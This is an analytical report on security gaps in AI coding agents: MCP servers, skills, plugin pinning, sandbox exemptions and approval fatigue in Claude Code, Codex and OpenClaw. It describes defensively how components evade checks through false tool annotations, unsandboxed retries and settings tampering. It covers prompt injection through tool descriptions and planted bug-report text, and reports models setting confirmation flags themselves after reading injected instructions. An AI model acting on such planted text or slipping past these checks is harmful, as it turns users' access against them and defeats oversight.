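Tool calls are easier to record than the effects of skills, according to Noma Security, a security vendor cited in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. A security team can record what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what the tool returns. The team can also see that an agent loaded a skill, but the skill's instructions then act inside the model's reasoning. If the agent later deletes a file, the team may see the deletion but can only guess whether a particular sentence in a skill caused it.

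Suppose the developer's database skill includes an instruction to "clean up obsolete records" after each change, and the agent deletes some old customer records a few minutes later. The log shows the skill's name and the deletion, but not whether the model acted on that instruction, the developer's request or a comment in the code. Claude Code's classifier may have even less information. Anthropic's list of what the classifier reads doesn't include the text of skills, so it has to judge the deletion without the instruction that may have caused it.

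Noma has a commercial interest in the gap, but its distinction holds up with some qualifications. A tool's description and results also enter the context and influence the model, and a log of parameters shows that influence no better than it shows a skill's. A skill's script, however, leaves a trace when the model runs it through the shell. Skills are also easier to review in one respect, because anyone can read the whole text before installing it. According to Noma, skills are usually static files updated by hand, whereas a host that always loads the latest version of an MCP server may run different code tomorrow.

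Noma advises controlling what the agent can do after it has read a skill, for example by requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. This makes sense because it works even if nobody can determine which instruction the model followed.

### What logs add afterwards

Logs are most useful when something else has already raised an alarm. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), Codex can export a log of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the connections its network proxy allowed or refused. When security software on an OpenAI employee's laptop reports something unusual, the alert can show that a process started or a file changed, and the Codex logs help staff work out why.

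An AI agent at OpenAI first assesses the alert by comparing it with the employee's original request, the tool calls made by the employee's agent, and the approvals. It passes its analysis to the security team, which can then separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need a response. OpenAI also uses the logs to learn which MCP servers its staff use, which a company needs to know before it can set rules for those servers.

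None of this stops the first incident. If the developer's database server sends the customer table to its publisher, her company may be able to use the logs to find the session and warn its customers, but the data will already be gone. The logs may not show what caused the alert, because a server running outside the sandbox could make the connection without leaving an entry in the proxy's record. An investigator would then have an alert with no matching tool call, which would at least be a reason to examine the server.

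The records also need protection. By default, Codex keeps the transcripts of its automatic reviews in a folder on the user's machine, where a local server with the developer's full access could alter them. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code's classifier has by default blocked the agent from writing to its own session transcripts, but it reviews the agent's actions, not what a server's process does by itself. A company that relies on these records should send them to a separate system as events happen, which Codex's export feature allows.

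## Can a component exempt itself from the shared checks?

A component can exempt itself from any check that depends on what its author declares or chooses to do. Other exemptions need someone else to act, such as a repository owner, the user, an administrator or the host's maker.

The table lists the main switches. The entries for Claude Code's settings come from Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. The figures for MCP servers and hosts come from *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That study covers the source code of servers from 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry and of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent SDKs (kits for building agents).

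| Switch | Who can turn it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations on a tool (MCP) | Component's author | None, which the specification treats as destructive |
| A server's own confirmation before a destructive action (MCP) | Component's author | Absent for an estimated 90% of destructive tools |
| Receiving the sandbox state (Codex, May 2026) | Component's author | Not received |
| New code for an installed plugin (Claude Code and Codex, September 2026) | Author and marketplace | Updates install in the background |
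| Allow rules in a repository (Claude Code) | Repository, once the user trusts the folder | Ignored until then |
| List of commands that run outside the sandbox (Claude Code) | Repository, user or administrator | Empty |
| Rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox (Claude Code) | The model requests it; the user, the classifier or an allow rule approves it | Possible |
| Sandbox on or off (Claude Code) | User, unless the administrator has set it | Off |
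| The sandbox's limits on files (Claude Code) | User or administrator | On whenever the sandbox is on |
| Approval before MCP calls (41 open-source hosts and SDKs) | Host's maker sets the default | No approval step in 32 of the 41 |

### Labels that the author writes

Annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether the tool deals with anything outside a closed system. MCP's maintainers explained in March 2026 that if a tool's author leaves these out, the defaults assume the riskier answer to each. The author therefore has to claim that a tool is safe before a host relaxes any checks, but the protocol does not test the claim.

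In Codex, such a claim can remove the approval prompt. OpenAI promised in its May 2026 documentation that Codex would always ask before a destructive call, but this covers only tools whose authors label them destructive. Yao and colleagues found the rule in the code of Codex's command-line version, which prompts unless the author has labelled the tool non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. Whoever wrote the developer's database server could therefore remove the prompt for the deletion tool by falsely labelling it non-destructive and read-only.

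Under the current MCP specification, as Yao and colleagues quote it, clients are still supposed to distrust annotations unless the server is trusted. The rule was a compromise that leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them. When the annotations were first under review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely.

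Yao and colleagues' data also roughly indicate how often the labels are wrong. Two language models, with a third settling disagreements, read the code of 366 sampled tools and classed 269 as destructive. Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every host prompted for any tool without a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label. In 5.4% of pairings of a host with a destructive tool, the call would still run without approval because the tool's developer had labelled it as safe and the server didn't ask for confirmation. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when the destructive tools that their automated search had missed are included.

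Some of those labels may be defensible. Two people checked a sample of the classifications, and in five of the 56 cases they were sure about, they judged that the models had classified a reversible or harmless action as destructive. Still, the result suggests that missing labels are a bigger problem than false ones. A host that follows the specification's defaults would catch most destructive tools, but it would also ask the user about more harmless ones. Among the harmless tools the search had flagged, the share that trigger a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% in the 25 hosts that are applications.

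Accurately marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, because they either prompted the user regardless of the label or didn't prompt at all.

Other studies cover more tools or a different kind of mismatch. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counts annotations on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. It finds that the fields are widely used but too coarse to express, for example, how to undo an action. It does not establish whether the annotations are true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares tools' code with their written descriptions, which are separate from annotations, and cautions that a mismatch may come from ordinary documentation drift. Annotations could become outdated in the same way if, for example, an author added a delete option to a tool that only read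 data and forgot to change its "read-only" label.

### Signals that a server can ignore

A host can also tell a component which limits apply and rely on the component to respect them. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* reports that Codex has been able to attach its sandbox state to a tool call since version 0.125.0, released in April 2026. The state includes the sandbox mode, the writable folders, the network policy and the approval policy. Codex sends it only to servers that declare support for it.

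Suppose the developer puts Codex in read-only mode and asks about the duplicate customer. A database server written to use the signal could see the mode and return a plan for the deletion without carrying it out. An unmodified server would receive the request without the sandbox state and delete the row. A server written to ignore the restriction could leave out the declaration of support, or it could declare support, read the state and delete the row anyway. Declaring support would also give it a description of the agent's limits that it didn't otherwise need.

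Vaughan says the metadata is advisory and warns against using it as a security boundary. He adds that Codex's operating-system sandbox still enforces the real limits, but local servers probably run outside that sandbox. If so, read-only mode restricts the shell but not the database server.

According to Vaughan, the server declares its support during MCP's opening handshake. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed that handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and a client that wants to know a server's capabilities in advance can now send a separate request. In both versions, the server's author decides what the server declares.

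A server's safeguards can also depend on the host's cooperation. Through a feature called elicitation, an MCP server can have the host ask the user a question before a destructive action. This works only if the host supports it, and the specification doesn't say whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host doesn't. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools in their sample that elicit a confirmation by default. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of these refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 fall back on a confirmation flag that the model can set by itself. In their tests, models that had read a planted instruction often set such a flag without any human involvement.

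One of the servers, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default because its author expects the host to control destructive calls, but many hosts don't. Of the 32 hosts with no approval step, 26 also don't show a server's questions to the user by default. When a server like this runs on one of these hosts, no person sees the deletion, because each developer has left the check to the other, even if neither is malicious.

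### Code that changes after approval

A remembered approval such as "always allow" is tied to the name of a server and tool, so it also applies to any code that later runs under that name. For example, the publisher of a user's remote issue tracker can replace the code on its own machines at any time without changing any file on the user's laptop.

Approving a numbered version is somewhat better, but whoever controls a code repository can usually move a version label to different code. Pinning a plugin to one commit, a saved state of the project, is meant to solve this problem. Git, the version-control system that most plugin repositories use, identifies each commit by a fingerprint computed from its contents. Different contents produce a different fingerprint, so the pin should identify one exact body of code. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes the intended guarantee: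 a reviewer examines the code at one commit, the marketplace pins that commit, and the same code runs from then on.

Even a pin that works perfectly can't make up for a careless review, and it doesn't cover a remote service that the plugin contacts while it runs. The marketplace can also change the pin. As of September 2026, Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When a marketplace moves a pin to a newer commit, the new code can therefore reach people who installed the plugin months ago, without any action on their part.

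The guarantee also depends on the host. In September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not verify that the plugin code they had fetched was the code at the pinned commit. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot by 18 September. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub answered that its own platform prevents the problem, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google declined to patch Gemini CLI, which it had deprecated, and pointed users to its newer agent, Antigravity.

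AIR has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells plugin-security products and says they protected its customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI both made fixes, which makes the finding hard to dismiss. AIR also argues that no marketplace could have fully repaired the flaw, because the host, not the marketplace, turns a pin into code on the user's machine.

### Settings that arrive with a repository

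A repository can contain settings for the agent that works on it, including permission rules, hooks and which marketplaces to install plugins from. A developer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's agent settings.

Claude Code reads settings from several places and, as of October 2026, ranks them in this order, according to Anthropic:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its staff;
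2. settings the user passes when starting the program;
3. the user's personal settings for this one project;
4. the shared settings in the repository;
5. the user's personal settings for all projects.

If two places set the same key, the value from the higher one normally applies. Lists, such as the list of allow rules, mostly merge, so each place can add entries but can't remove another's.

A repository's settings take precedence over the user's general settings, which helps teams because everyone working on a project gets the same configuration. If this applied to every setting, a stranger's project would be dangerous, so Claude Code treats settings that loosen protection differently.

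Some of a repository's settings take effect only after the user says she trusts the folder, including allow rules, access to additional directories, new plugin marketplaces and most environment variables. Rules that deny an action or require the user's approval apply at once, which makes sense because an attacker gains little by adding restrictions.

Claude Code ignores other repository settings that would loosen its restrictions, even after the user trusts the repository. These settings can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission prompts. They also can't switch off the sandbox's limits on files, let sandboxed commands launch other Mac applications outside the sandbox, or authorise the sandbox's proxy to send the user's real credentials to a server.

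As of October 2026, the repository can still add commands to the list that runs outside the sandbox, and add folders that sandboxed commands may write to, unless an administrator or the user has locked the relevant settings. Commands that run outside the sandbox still have to pass the permission rules, but those may by then include the repository's own allow rules. The developer may think that trusting a folder only lets the agent read it, but she is also accepting its author's choices about what the agent may do without asking.

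Several of these restrictions are recent, so even a guide written a few months ago may be wrong about them. Until version 2.1.257, a repository's file could start Claude Code in the mode that skips prompts, and until version 2.1.285, it could restore unsandboxed retries that the user had turned off in their general settings.

### What the user and the administrator decide

The user can loosen the restrictions much more than a repository can, by leaving the sandbox off, excluding commands from it or approving a retry outside it. The model can request a retry after a command fails in the sandbox and it has looked at the error. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user then sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", while in auto mode the classifier decides. If an existing allow rule matches the command, the rule also approves the retry without a prompt.

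Suppose the checking script in the developer's database skill fails inside the sandbox because it needs a direct connection to the database. The script can't leave the sandbox by itself, but its failure gives the model a reason to request a retry outside it, and the developer a reason to agree. If she once allowed that command permanently, perhaps because she assumed it would stay sandboxed, that permission now lets it run outside the sandbox.

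By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the operating system doesn't support it or a required package is missing. An administrator can change this with managed settings that turn the sandbox on, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and forbid retrying commands outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, the setting that forbids these retries makes the sandbox "admin-required", and from version 2.1.285 Claude Code then ignores repository settings that would loosen it.

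Managed settings override settings at lower levels. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, as of August 2026, describes a few exceptions in which a stricter lower-level value still applies. So the developer can be more cautious than her company requires, for example by turning off the connectors from her Claude account even if the company's settings permit them.

A developer can also loosen the company's policy, because the settings merge her lists with the company's. An administrator can lock some lists, including the allowed network domains, so that only the company's entries count. The list of commands excluded from the sandbox has no such lock, so a company that requires the sandbox on every laptop still can't use these settings to stop a developer from excluding a particular command. A managed settings file on a laptop doesn't apply to sessions on Anthropic's servers, so a company that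 uses both has to deliver its policy from Anthropic's console as well.

According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex gives administrators similar powers over its automatic reviewer. They can restrict which reviewers a user may select, and they can supply a review policy that overrides the user's own.

### Files that a command may not change

Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof also applies to the settings files. According to Anthropic, a command that could edit these files might grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox.

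Claude Code's sandbox therefore denies writes to these files even inside folders where commands may otherwise write. The protected paths include the project's settings, skills, hooks and MCP configuration, and most of the user's own Claude Code folder. They also include shell start-up files and Git's hooks, which other programs run later without any sandbox. Permission rules and entries in the list of writable folders don't lift the protection. Only switching off the sandbox's file limits altogether removes it, and a repository can't do that. On Linux, the sandbox also puts an empty read-only placeholder where a protected file doesn't exist yet, so that a command can't create one.

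Codex has a shorter list of protected paths. In its default mode, the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside the workspace are read-only, although OpenAI's May 2026 description includes `.codex` and `.agents` only if they already exist as folders.

These protections don't restrict the developer's database server or formatting hook, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The operating system would let either edit her personal settings file. Claude Code watches that file and applies most changes to the running session. A hostile local server could therefore change any setting that the developer could change by editing the file, and she might never see a prompt. To prevent this, she would have to run the server in an isolated environment that can't reach her settings.

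How much a component can do alone depends on where it runs. The remote issue tracker can't access any file on the laptop. Its publisher controls its annotations, its response to signals and its code, but the annotations have no effect unless the host or the user believes them. The skill's script can leave the sandbox only through an approved retry or an exclusion. The local database server has all the controls available to a publisher and can also change the developer's settings. Managed settings are protected from it only if the developer's account can't modify them, so a company that gives developers administrator rights on their laptops may have given the same rights to every local server they install.

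## Why do makers and users keep exemptions?

Most of the exemptions that makers explain in their documentation exist because a protection blocked a tool people needed, and an exemption was the fastest way to get it working again. Users also get frequent approval prompts, and many respond by turning them off.

### How a broken tool becomes an exemption

Suppose the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, and the checking script in her database skill can no longer reach the database. Someone has to repair the script, adjust the sandbox, or exempt the script from it.

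The script uses a database driver whose author could make it work inside the sandbox. This would keep the protection intact and help everyone who uses the driver. But the author gains little from the work and may never do it, and the developer can't wait for the fix.

She could instead open the sandbox slightly, for example by allowing one more folder or address. This takes minutes if she knows what the script needs. If she doesn't, she has to find out, and then do the same for the next tool that fails. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

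An exemption takes one line in a settings file and gets a failing script running at once, even if nobody understands why it failed. Any harm comes later and may fall on other people, such as the customers whose records the script can reach. The person choosing usually has a failing command and work to finish, so she often chooses the exemption. Makers and users of older software platforms have faced the same pressure.

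### Why a database client fails inside the sandbox

The cautious fix doesn't work for the database failure. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox runs in a separate network space with no connection to the machine's own network. On macOS, the operating system blocks connections to almost everything except the sandbox's proxy. Claude Code stores the proxy's address in environment variables, which are named values that a program can read when it starts.

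Common download tools such as curl and npm use these variables, so they can connect once the user has allowed their destination. Most database drivers ignore them and try to connect directly, which the sandbox blocks even if the user has allowed the database's address.

The error message is also misleading. A tool that uses the proxy triggers a network prompt or gets a clear refusal, but the driver reports that the network is unreachable or that it can't find the address. As of 21 October 2026, Anthropic's suggested fix is to exclude the script from the sandbox and add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each run. The script then runs with the developer's full access. If it is in her working directory, the agent can also edit it, so she needs to read it before each approval.

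A host's maker can sometimes do the repair itself. Git doesn't send its SSH connections (encrypted logins to another machine) through the proxy on its own, so Claude Code makes it do so. This works on Linux, but on macOS the connection can't authenticate to the proxy, so the same git command fails.

### Exclusions, retries and failing open in Claude Code

The same documentation lists other tools that break in the sandbox. Some of the fixes don't reduce protection, while others run the tool entirely outside the sandbox.

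| Tool or task | Why it fails | Suggested fix | What the fix gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jest, a test runner | Its file-watching helper is incompatible with the sandbox | Run Jest without the helper | Nothing |
| Tools that write outside the project, such as npm | The sandbox blocks the folder | Allow that folder | Every sandboxed command can write there |
| Git over SSH on macOS | The connection can't authenticate to the proxy | Switch to HTTPS, or exclude git's network commands | Nothing with HTTPS; otherwise git can reach any host |
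| GitHub's and Google Cloud's command-line tools on macOS | They may fail to verify a server's certificate | Exclude each tool | The tool runs with the user's full access and stored credentials |
| `docker compose`, which starts a group of containers | Docker is incompatible with the sandbox | Exclude the commands needed | Those commands run with the user's full access |
| Reaching a server on the same Linux machine | Each sandboxed command has its own private local network | Exclude the command | The command has no file or network limits |

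Anthropic recommends allowing access to a specific folder rather than excluding a tool from the sandbox, and it has made exclusions fairly narrow. If the agent chains several commands in one line, the whole line stays sandboxed unless every command matches an exclusion. A script that calls Docker internally also stays sandboxed.

But narrow matching doesn't help much with `docker compose`. That command follows instructions in a file that normally sits in the project, where the agent can write, so the agent can largely decide what the excluded command does. Anthropic warns that the agent can change such a file and then run it outside the sandbox.

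When a sandboxed command fails, the model can request to run it again without the sandbox, which exempts that single command. In Claude Code's bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, this retry runs without anyone's approval. Bypass mode also lets sandboxed commands connect to hosts outside the allowed list, unless a stricter setting forbids it. The sandbox is therefore a much weaker boundary in bypass mode than a user may expect. Users can turn retries off, or add a rule that forces a prompt for each shell retry even in bypass mode.

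Claude Code "fails open" by default, meaning that if its sandbox can't start, it carries on without one. Anthropic doesn't explain this default, but its documentation shows the problems that failing closed would cause. If an administrator makes Claude Code fail closed, it exits at startup on every native Windows machine, because the sandbox doesn't run there. The administrator then has to send the setting only to Mac and Linux machines, or move the Windows users into a Linux environment or a container. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a separate protection called AppArmor stops the sandbox from working until someone adds a profile for it. If a maker failed closed by default, all of these users would complain immediately, whereas with failing open, some might not notice that they have no sandbox.

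### Failing MCP calls in Codex

In the older warning in *Update README.md*, OpenAI justified exempting trusted MCP calls from the sandbox as a class, so that they could work with outside services "without being blocked by sandbox restrictions". The exemption spares users the failure that the developer had with her script, and nobody has to work out which addresses each server needs.

An MCP server's need for access justifies a smaller exemption than the one OpenAI described. A server for an issue tracker needs to reach the tracker, but it doesn't need to read the user's login keys or write to her home folder. Another reason given in the README is that users configure and trust these tools themselves. But a user who installs a server for its tools may not have thought about what else its process can open.

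When MCP calls do fail, users may find that removing the sandbox helps. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, reports that calls to a local server failed in both sandboxed modes and succeeded with full access. The error message was that the user had cancelled the call, and the same server worked when the poster called it directly. The poster had also set Codex never to ask for approval. The calls may have needed an approval that nobody could give, in which case the sandbox's limits on files and networks weren't the problem. The post is one person's account of a pre-release version and doesn't establish the cause.

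Pull request 260 to `codex-plugin-cc`, an OpenAI plugin that hands tasks to Codex, proposed full access because MCP calls were failing. According to OpenAI, full access removes both the file and the network boundaries, so the change would have lifted the limits on every shell command to make some tool calls work. A pull request is only a proposal, so by itself it is evidence of the pressure on contributors but not much evidence of OpenAI's own policy.

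A different failure in the same plugin led to a narrower proposed repair. Tasks that needed to write files kept failing because the plugin always told Codex never to ask for approval, which made Codex silently treat its writable sandbox as read-only. On 4 July 2026, the GitHub user mvanhorn (2026), in *fix: pass on-request approval policy for write-capable task runs*, proposed letting Codex ask for approval during these tasks. Writes inside the sandbox then worked without prompts because they never needed to leave it. Tasks that only read files kept the old setting. The proposal was still open two days later.

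Someone had to reproduce the fault without the plugin and compare two approval settings to find this repair. Full access would presumably have fixed the symptom without that work. An equally narrow repair may not have existed for the MCP calls, and two proposals to one plugin are too few to establish how often contributors choose the broader fix.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts also push users to keep exemptions, even when every tool works. Each prompt interrupts the user's work, usually over something harmless. This can lead to what Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

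Sandboxing is partly a response to this. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage", but didn't say how many employees this covered, over what period, or how it made the comparison. The figure also counts only prompts, so it doesn't measure whether fewer harmful actions went ahead. In *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says it chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of allowed commands because users would have to step in less often.

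Users who see prompts nearly always approve them. Anthropic's telemetry showed an approval rate of roughly 93% in Claude Code, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit, but judging a plan is very different from judging a single command.

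Anthropic's study with paid testers is better evidence, because only 13.6% of them refused the clearly dangerous command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But the testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces human approval. Even so, the refusal rate is so low that prompts are clearly a weak protection once someone has seen dozens of them.

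Many users eventually remove the prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking;
- 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command;
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks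 entirely.

Anthropic's figures on permission prompts for shell commands are the most detailed a maker has published on how often people use exemptions. They don't cover how many users exclude commands from the sandbox, how often commands run outside it after a retry, or how many sessions continue without it because it couldn't start. They also don't separate out approvals of MCP tools. The illustrative snapshot from OpenAI by Trębacz and colleagues comes closer to a count of sandbox exits. In it, about 7% of actions needed more than the sandbox allowed and received the reviewer's approval. The snapshot covers OpenAI's own use, which may not resemble anyone else's.

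### Reducing prompts without broad exemptions

Makers have tried to reduce prompts without removing them entirely. By April 2026, Anthropic had added a skill to Claude Code that searches past sessions for common read-only shell commands and MCP calls, then proposes a list of them to allow. A list based on what someone runs should be narrower than a rule that allows all of Python. But allow rules also apply when a command is retried outside the sandbox, so a user who accepts the list to avoid prompts may also loosen her sandbox.

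OpenAI tells Codex users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first. They can add the folders they need and allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. OpenAI warns that broad rules for tools like Python "often erase the very boundary" that its reviewer is meant to guard.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team is stricter about repeated approvals. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a new approval every time an action would break the sandbox's limits, and calls it inadequate to approve an action once and then let it run many times. The team also warns that users get used to approving without reading. To keep prompts rare, it would let the agent read and write freely in the workspace (apart from configuration files), allow a few specific operations elsewhere, and block access to critical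 files even if the user approves it. Someone still has to decide which operations to allow, and users avoid that work by writing a broad rule.

### OpenClaw's refusal to run uncontained components

OpenClaw, an agent host that can run Codex, makes the opposite choice when its sandbox can't contain a component. As of 9 September 2026, OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes* says that the local Codex process stays on the host machine even when OpenClaw's sandbox is on. Any MCP server that Codex started would therefore run outside the sandbox, so OpenClaw turns off the user's MCP servers, plugins that depend on connected apps, and Codex's own way of running code. The agent can still run shell commands through tools that OpenClaw's sandbox supports.

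An experimental option lets Codex run code in an environment backed by OpenClaw's sandbox. If Codex can't register that environment, the run stops instead of falling back to the host. OpenClaw describes its default as fail-closed too.

Under OpenClaw's choice, the developer would have to work without her database server while the sandbox is on. This would protect her source code and login keys from that server, but she couldn't ask the agent to remove the duplicate customer through it. The choice puts the whole burden of the incompatibility on the user at once, which may explain why makers with many users who depend on MCP servers have avoided it.

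She could get the server back by turning OpenClaw's sandbox off. Local Codex sessions then run by default with full access and no approval prompts, unless the machine's Codex requirements forbid this. OpenClaw chose this default so that unattended sessions don't stop at prompts nobody is there to answer. A user who needs one blocked server may end up with no sandbox and no prompts for the whole session. OpenClaw hasn't published how often users turn the sandbox off, so it's hard to say whether its refusal leaves them safer overall than a narrow exemption for one server would.

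## How far does one weak component lower the security of the whole agent?

One server exempted from the shared safety layers can compromise the whole agent if that server can reach everything the agent can. If it can reach only a test database, the damage is probably limited to that database.

### The combined risk of twenty components

Suppose an agent has n components, and any one of them could compromise the whole agent. Over a year, component i does so with probability pᵢ, perhaps because its author is hostile or because an attacker finds a flaw in it. If these events are independent, the agent stays safe only when every component does, so:

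total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of twenty components has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99 to the power of twenty, or 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance that at least one is not. A small risk per component therefore becomes a large one across twenty. The 1% is an assumption, not a measured rate of hostile components.

Now suppose nineteen authors each halve their component's risk from 1% to 0.5%, while the twentieth lets his rise to 10%. The total risk is still 18.2%, so one author's neglect has cancelled the others' improvements. If the developer uninstalls the twentieth component, the total drops to 9.1%.

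The formula treats attacks as chance events. If an attacker can inspect all twenty components and choose the easiest to attack, the weakest one matters even more.

### Why an author may invest too little

The security of an agent is what economists call a public good, because everyone who depends on the agent benefits from it, whether or not they helped to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares rules for how individual contributions to such a good combine. Under the usual total-effort rule, the contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest does.

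*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies these rules to computer systems. Each party chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and gains v if the system works. Its expected payoff is v·P(F) − c·x, where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works.

For example, suppose the chance of failure is e to the power of −F, so each unit of protection, F, removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If the agent failed, the developer would lose 100, while her database server's author would lose only 5, perhaps in reputation. For each of them, the effort of adding one unit is equivalent to a loss of 1. The developer would want 4.6 units, which leaves a 1% chance of failure, but the author would stop at 1.6 units, which leaves a 20% chance.

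| Rule | Who makes the effort | Chance of failure when each suits himself or herself | Chance of failure that is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Both, 1.6 units each | 20% | 1.9% |
| Total effort | The developer alone, 4.6 units | 1% | 0.95% |
| Best shot | The developer alone, 4.6 units | 1% | 0.95% |

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort the developer makes beyond the author's 1.6 units is wasted. The author stops there because they have less to lose than the developer. If the author also stood to lose 100, both would choose 4.6 units, which would also be best for them jointly. Varian proves this for any number of identical parties. The rule itself discourages free riding, because nobody can rely on someone else's effort to replace their own. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989)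 predicted the least free riding under this rule and the most under best shot, and their experiments confirmed this.

A component's author may have little reason to secure it, because much of the loss from an attack falls on the developer who uses it, her employer and its customers. Adding components makes this worse, since each new author may care less about security, or find it more expensive, than all the others. Popularity may also widen the gap between the attacker's incentive and the author's. In Varian's model, an attacker gives up when his cost, relative to his gain, is higher than the defender's cost relative to the defender's stake. A server that thousands of agents use offers the attacker a larger gain, but its author's stake may hardly grow.

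Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party who falls short of it pays for the others' losses. The database author would then face the developer's loss of 100 as well as his own 5 if he fell short, which gives him a reason to meet the standard. Making him pay however careful he was would work less well, because the developer would expect compensation and have little reason to do her own part. Either rule would be hard to apply to a free server whose author is anonymous or has no money, especially if no one can tell from the logs which component failed.

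### What the components share

An agent resembles the weakest-link case when its components share access. In Claude Code, the developer's formatting hook and her local database server both run with her full privileges. The hook needs only her source files, but a hostile version could also read her login keys. The hook's security therefore matters as much as the server's, even though it only formats code.

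Credentials can have the same effect. Help Net Security, reporting on a white paper by Noma Security, describes a common failure in which an agent runs under one permanent service account with broad access, so any successful attack gains everything the account can reach. If the developer's company gives the database server and the skill's script the same database password, it can't cut off one without breaking the other, and the database's log won't show which of them deleted a row.

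*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes an MCP server that runs Git commands with its own privileges and doesn't check who sent the request. Any program that can reach the server can therefore use those privileges.

The model's context, which includes every server's tool descriptions, is harder to divide than accounts or passwords. *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that text in one server's tool description could change how a model used other servers' tools. The clients and models the company tested, including Claude Desktop, followed such text. The user's approval of the first server's tools offered no protection, because the model never needed to call them.

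MCP's separate connections don't prevent this, because a hostile server's instructions can still reach the database server through the model. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls this "cross-server tool shadowing" and gives the example of a model adding an unauthorised recipient to an email it sends through a trusted tool. The client may also call the wrong tool if two servers offer tools with the same name, according to *MCPGuard* (2025).

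*Les Dissonances* (Li and Liao, 2025) examined 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. It found 75% vulnerable to attacks in which another tool inserts itself into the agent's task, then collects or corrupts data. This figure doesn't measure how common such malicious tools are.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A program can also misuse its authority without being hostile or even badly written. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file,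 which the user had no authority to do, and the billing information was lost.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Hardy considered making it refuse certain file names, but some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when written and became unsafe only when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission.

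When a developer's model reads a bug report in which a stranger has planted instructions, it is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. The stranger can't open the customer database, just as the Tymshare user couldn't write to the billing file, but the model can query the database on the developer's behalf. If the model follows the planted instructions, it uses her access for the stranger's purpose. The report could not have exposed the customer records before she installed the database server.

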